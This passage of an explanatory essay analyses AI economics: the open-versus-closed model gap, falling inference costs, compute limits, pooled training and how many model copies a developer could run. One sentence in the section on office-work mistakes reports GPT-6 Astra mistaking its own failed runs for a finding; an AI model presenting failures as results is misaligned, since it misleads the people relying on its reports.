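Differences in scores can also be misleading, because once most models get nearly everything right on a test, months of progress may add only a point or two. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that the average gap between open and closed models on leading benchmarks was 0.5 percentage points in August 2024 and close to zero in February 2025. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which measures the gap in time, puts DeepSeek-V3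 almost ten months behind in December 2024.

The estimated lag depends on the method, even for a single model. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out 2.2 months after the first closed model with the same score on the Intelligence Index, but a comparison based on which score thresholds each model had passed put it about five months behind.

The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. At 14 index points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of about five points. If the leaders doubled their pace and the others still followed four months later, the gap would be more than nine points.

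Not everyone can run a model whose weights have been published. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Many organisations will therefore rent access to open-weight models, though they can choose between several suppliers.

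### How fast does the same ability get cheaper?

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Mozilla found that the price of models comparable to GPT-4 fell more slowly, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, which is 50-fold overall or about 3.7-fold a year. The table shows how the cost of a workload that costs $1 million today would change.

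| Yearly fall in cost | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $1,000,000 | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 3.7-fold | $1,000,000 | $271,000 | $74,000 |

The two estimates measure different things. A price per token leaves out any savings from models that need fewer tokens to do the same work, and the price of an old ability may fall more slowly than that of a new one. Some costs have fallen much faster than either average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

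Competition from open-weight models pushes prices down, but the leading companies also sell cheap models, so a customer who wants a lower price doesn't necessarily have to leave them. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 per task, below the open-weight GLM-5.2 at $0.32. Kimi K3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.94 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Fable 5 and cost $1.04.

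The cost of matching an existing model's training falls more slowly than these running costs, by about fourfold a year on Epoch AI's assumptions about methods and chips. If Astra's training run cost $500 million, the low end of Infobae's range, another developer with access to the better methods could match it for about $120 million a year later and $30 million after two years, though OpenAI would have newer models by then.

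### What keeps the number of developers small?

**Computing power.** Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

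Even so, 7% of Colossus 2's computing power may be enough to train a medium-large model. If Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, Horinger has that of about 77,000. Astra's 100,000 GB200s were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, so in the same number of days Horinger could do a run about 30% as large as Astra's, near the top of the medium-large range. This assumes that Huawei's chips work as efficiently in a large run as Nvidia's, and that nobody else needs the site in the meantime. A shortage of chips would probably be a bigger problem in research, where developers have to run many experiments to find better methods, and in serving customers.

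American export controls on chips sold to China are meant to preserve this gap, but they have also encouraged Chinese developers to use domestic chips. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. GLM-5 scored about 147 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, ten points below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out that month. DeepSeek says Ascend 950 chips now handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a model on these chips is easier than training one, so V4.1 Flash is better evidence that China can run its models than that it can train larger ones.

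Many people in Washington want tighter controls so that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down. Qian asked several of them how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Qian also points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet people keep saying China is about to catch up.

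**The leading companies keep their best techniques secret**, and a follower can study a published model but not the failed experiments behind it. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report to protect its techniques. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. A developer that publishes its weights would find this hard to copy, because it may never see how people use the model.

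**Limits on distillation.** A developer can imitate another's model only after gaining access to it. A Chinese blogger, translated in ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, notes that many Chinese models approached Claude Fable 5's scores only after Anthropic had released it. The blogger thinks that copying a model through its public service doesn't fully reproduce it, and that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max were still a full generation behind.

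Governments could make distillation harder. In late July, less than a week after Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation by Chinese companies and suggested that it might ban American firms from using their models. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting open models, and the government did not ban Kimi K3. Leading developers could do more to stop imitation by keeping their best models internal, but they would lose the revenue from those models.

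Open-weight models are widely used but earn their developers little. Chinese models' share of the tokens that businesses used through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026, according to ITmedia. But developers of closed models received 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025, though that split may have changed since.

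Some developers are already becoming less open. Meta moved from the open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, Moonshot tightened its licence for Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. Developers are also waiting longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, increasingly for commercial reasons. China's government supports several of these companies, partly through an $8 billion fund. This support may keep them going without large profits, but the fund would pay for only a small part of a 10 GW cluster.

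### Can many small participants train a model together?

Independent groups could pool their chips over the internet to train a model that none could afford alone. This is harder than training across a single company's data centres, because the participants have slower connections and can't be sure everyone is honest. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares a heavily compressed record of the changes. The network has to reject useless or harmful contributions before combining the rest.

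*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest model from such a run. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and participants could join or leave freely during training. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 60% of the compute Meta used for Llama 2 70B in 2023, and 1,600 to 4,400 times less than the estimates for Astra.

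Covenant-72B shows that pooled training works, but it would have needed 16 to 44 times as much compute to count as medium-large today. Pooled runs would take three to four years to reach that range if they grew tenfold a year while the largest run grew fourfold. Each participant needs enough memory for a full copy of the model, so larger models would exclude many participants. Splitting the model between participants would avoid this memory limit, but they would then have to exchange data much more often.

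Pooling chips looks more practical after pretraining. Participants could start with a strong open-weight model and use their own chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which requires much less communication than pretraining. They would still depend on a company with a large data centre to train the original model and publish its weights.

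## Does automation need the largest model, or many copies of smaller ones?

Automation probably needs both, at different stages. The largest models tend to be the first to do difficult work, and cheaper ones can often do much of it a few months later. In November, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about 15% of the cost per task. But no model can do most jobs yet, and nobody knows whether the missing abilities will come from larger training runs or from better training of medium-large models.

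If only the largest models can do some essential work, automation has to wait for the next very large training run. If most work mainly needs reliability and low cost, medium-large models can do it with more reinforcement learning and inference compute. If large models matter mainly because they help developers make cheaper ones, automation needs large training runs first, then many copies of the cheaper models.

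### How far can longer thinking replace size?

A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that a developer could use a tenth of the training compute and get similar results with 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

More recent models roughly fit this estimate, as Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, the best models at one level of training compute needed about 111,300 tokens. The best models with a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but the token counts imply 14-fold.)

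Computation increases by a smaller factor than the number of tokens, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. A well-proportioned model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many active parameters, so 14 times as many tokens would take about 4.5 times as much computation.

Even so, heavy use can quickly cancel out the saving. For example, if a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP produces a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, a run a tenth as large would save about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But at these token counts, the smaller model would use about 10¹⁸ FLOP more on each hard question. After about 1.1 billion such questions, roughly one for each of OpenAI's users, the larger model would have used less compute in total, including training. Training a small model on more data avoids this problem, because the model doesn't need to generate extra tokens to get the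 same result.

Extra thinking also stops helping at some point. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release, and in every group scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. Newer models could usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher.

The value of longer thinking depends on the task too. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests how well models use tools while talking to a customer, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests. Two models,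 each tested at three levels of effort, are limited evidence, but the results suggest that longer thinking is a poorer substitute for size on the hardest work.

### When only the largest models will do

The case for waiting for larger models holds only if smaller models can't do some tasks however long they think, and automation can't get very far without those tasks.

The plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data support the first claim. Ruiloba Portilla also cites supporting evidence from Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a critical size can't learn some rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their limited capacity.

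Results in science also support this. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra on several tests at a fifth to a seventh of the cost. But Astra kept the highest score on a test of scientific research, 68.1%, at $23.80 per task compared with $5.47 for Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra then raised the record by nine points, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

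The second claim is strongest for AI research, because automating that research could bring forward the automation of everything else. It is also strong where people compete. A bank whose attackers use the best available model can't rely on a weaker one for defence, even if that weaker model would have been excellent a year earlier. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect much of today's AI work to become cheap and widely available, but they also make an exception for cyber-defence.

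For most office work, the second claim is weaker. A company can send its hardest tasks to the largest model and the rest to a cheaper one. If the largest model costs 6.7 times as much and a tenth of the tasks need it, the company's bill is 57% higher than if it used the cheaper model for everything. The company would still have to wait for a model that could do the hardest tenth, but it would need to run that model only on those tasks.

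A more serious objection is that the mistakes AI makes at work may have little to do with size. The top two models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index were among those that fell short of its employee standard in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own failed runs for a finding. A larger model might be less likely to do that, but so might a model of the same size with more training in checking its results. And if AI mainly lacks the ability to learn a job over several months, a training run ten times larger may not provide that ability.

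### When cheaper models are enough

The opposing argument starts from the fact that many jobs consist of ordinary steps that an AI has to get right nearly every time. If a job has 100 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. Reinforcement learning and repeated checking might improve reliability without a larger model, and the lower cost of smaller models would let companies use far more copies.

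GPT-6.2 Sol is the best recent evidence for this view. It matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score, and on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, it came within half a point of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI says many of its employees use Sol by default, including for technical work.

Most of Sol's saving of about 6.7-fold comes from its lower price per token. Its output costs $10 per million tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's $50. Sol is therefore probably a smaller model, but OpenAI hasn't published its size or training compute, so it may not count as medium-large. Better methods also make large models cheaper to use. On a test of multistep professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much.

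Whether a cheap model is good enough also depends on how much it costs to check its work. If someone checks every attempt and the AI tries again after each failure, the average cost is:

cost of an acceptable result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

GPT-6 Astra cost $7.70 per task on Artificial Analysis's main index, and 15% of that is about $1.15. Suppose a large model costs $7.70 per task and succeeds 80% of the time on some kind of work, while a cheaper model costs $1.15 and succeeds 60% of the time. These success rates are invented for illustration.

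| Cost of checking one attempt | Large model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 | $2 |
| $10 | $22 | $19 |
| $30 | $47 | $52 |
| $100 | $135 | $169 |

The cheaper model costs less overall if checking each attempt costs less than about $18.50. Above that, its extra failures add more to the checking bill than its lower price saves. Medium-large models should therefore do best at work that a computer can check, such as code with good tests. For a legal opinion that takes a senior lawyer an hour to review, the largest model may be worth paying for even if it is only slightly more reliable.

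The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and that the checker is always right. A model that fails because it doesn't understand the task will probably fail again. Automatic checking can also be poor. On the Remote Labor Index, at least two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects that an AI judge accepted did not satisfy the human evaluators. More inference compute would produce more attempts, but this judge could not reliably pick out the good ones.

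Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a scenario they call Cognitive Industrialization, in which AI becomes much cheaper to run. They assume that each year hardware becomes 1.5 times as cost-effective and better methods make running a model at least three times as efficient. Together these would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if the best models stopped improving, the cognitive work that today's AI can do would become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers.

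Genewein and colleagues give two reasons why costs might fall less than this. Much useful work might need larger models, which take more computation to run. Developers might also use much of the extra computing power for research or for generating training data, leaving less for customers.

A bigger gap between this scenario and the automation of most cognitive work is that lower costs spread the abilities AI already has, and those don't yet include doing most jobs from start to finish. Many of the achievements that Genewein and colleagues expect to become cheap are mathematical proofs, faster algorithms and large programming projects, such as translating 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. A computer can check most of these results. There is a strong case that medium-large models will do a great deal of such work, but a weaker one for work that needs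 an experienced person's judgement.

### How many copies could a company run?

The hardware that trains a model can run a very large number of copies of it afterwards. Suppose a developer trains a model with N active parameters on D tokens in T seconds. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so the hardware does 6ND ÷ T operations a second. Generating a token takes about 2N, so the same hardware could generate 3D ÷ T tokens a second. If each copy writes r tokens a second:

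copies = 3D ÷ (T × r)

With 160 trillion training tokens, a run of 10 million seconds (about 116 days) and 50 tokens a second for each copy, this gives:

3 × 1.6 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (10⁷ × 50) = 960,000 copies

Fifty tokens a second is a realistic speed, since Artificial Analysis measured 52 for GPT-6 Astra. If each copy worked around the clock and did as much per hour as a person, 960,000 copies would do the work of about 4.2 million full-time employees. The model's size cancels out of the formula because a larger model needs more hardware to train in the same time. The same hardware could, however, run ten times as many copies of a model with a tenth of the active parameters.

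This estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that hardware runs a model as efficiently as it trains one. In practice, chips are less efficient when running a model because their processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model. Using the middle of each range halves the number of copies to 480,000.

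Agents also have to read instructions, files and web pages. If this takes as much computation as writing, the number falls to 240,000. If the company also uses half the hardware for research, it falls to 120,000. Each copy also needs memory for its own task, and long documents take more computation than the formula allows for. Some copies would have to check the others' work or repeat failed attempts.

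A company can still run more copies than this, because it has more chips than it uses for any one training run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, around seven times as many as it seems to have used to train Astra. Efficiency is also improving. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that takes into account memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing power grew 2.6-fold. But demand for tokens seems to have grown much faster than supply, as Mantell and Stewart reported in June.

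AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs, each thinking at 500 words a second, on 6% of its computing power. At about 0.75 words per token, that is about 670 million tokens a second, 14 times the upper bound for the whole training cluster in the example above. The forecast relies on specialised chips and much more efficient methods.

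Running many copies of a model helps most with work that splits into separate parts. Two thousand copies can translate twice as many documents as one thousand. The same doubling would speed up AI research by much less, because the copies would have to share the chips available for experiments. Extra copies also help little if the model can't do the job at all.

### How developers divide their compute

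Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, research and development took about three-quarters of its compute spending. Anthropic still used most of its compute for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its reported cloud bill was $6.8 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on training models, which suggests a share of about 60%.

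AI developers spend only a small part of their research and development budgets on the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu calculated the share for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which published their spending when they went public.

| Developer | Period | Research and training | Inference | Final runs as a share of research and training |
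|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 74% | 26% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half | – |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60% | About 40% | – |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | – | – | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | – | – | 12.3% |

The rest goes to experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never release. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of computation is probably somewhat higher because experiments use chips less efficiently.

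An even split between training and inference is about what theory would recommend. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend similar amounts on each, as long as they can trade one for the other. A simple formula from Epoch AI shows why:

output ∝ inference compute × training computeᶜ

Doubling the number of copies doubles output. The exponent c measures how much extra inference compute a company needs to make up for a smaller training run. If c is 1, a company that trains with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much inference compute to produce the same output. If c is 2, it needs 100 times as much. The best share of compute to use for training is c ÷ (1 + c), which is half when c is 1 and two-thirds when c is 2.

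If c is 1, the formula also implies that a company with twice as many chips for both purposes could produce four times as much. That gives large companies a reason to keep training larger models even when they could run more copies instead. But the formula can hold over only a few orders of magnitude, since thinking for longer stops helping at some point.

It also treats training as one run, while most of OpenAI's research budget goes to things other than final training runs. If final runs still take about a tenth of that budget, they use only 5% of OpenAI's computing power. Cancelling all of them would free enough chips for about 10% more inference. A company like OpenAI can therefore train a larger model without giving up many copies of its current one. Running the larger model for customers then takes more computing power than training it.

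### Large models as teachers and researchers

A large model might be worth training even if hardly any customers used it. It could generate training data for a smaller model, score the smaller model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and help researchers find better methods. The developer could then run many copies of the smaller model. On this view, progress needs very large training runs, but cheaper models do most of the automated work.

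GPT-6.2 Sol fits this pattern if OpenAI trained it partly on Astra's output. But better methods unrelated to Astra could have produced the same result.

The evidence is clearer that developers learn from other companies' models. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. A company that can copy what works should need fewer experiments. But Epoch AI points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so a strong model to learn from doesn't remove most of the cost of research. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research budget on final runs than OpenAI did, but much of the difference comes from one family of video models. Without it, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to those of Zhipu AI and OpenAI.

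The main objection is that the teacher may not need to be larger than the student. A developer can give a model a long time to work on problems, keep its best answers, and train a new model of the same size to produce similar answers faster. It can then repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in a similar way, by training on the moves it found through long searches. If this works for most cognitive tasks, developers could keep improving medium-large models without another very large training run.

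Outsiders can't easily tell how much the leading companies already do this. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions are in place, since models have become smaller for their training compute and cheaper to run, but can't observe the process directly. The process also requires a way to recognise the best answers, which again favours mathematics and programming. A larger teacher model might help most where no automatic check exists, because it could judge the answers better.

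This makes it important to know whether developers use their inference compute to serve users or to train new models, a distinction Ord (2025) draws in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. The developer pays for extra computation every time a model reasons for longer to answer a customer, whereas using that computation to produce training data is a one-time expense that benefits every copy of the next model.

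If large models matter mainly for doing research and training cheaper models, halting larger training runs would slow automation only after a delay. Developers could keep using their largest existing models to improve cheaper ones, perhaps for years, though each round would probably bring smaller gains if the large model stayed the same.
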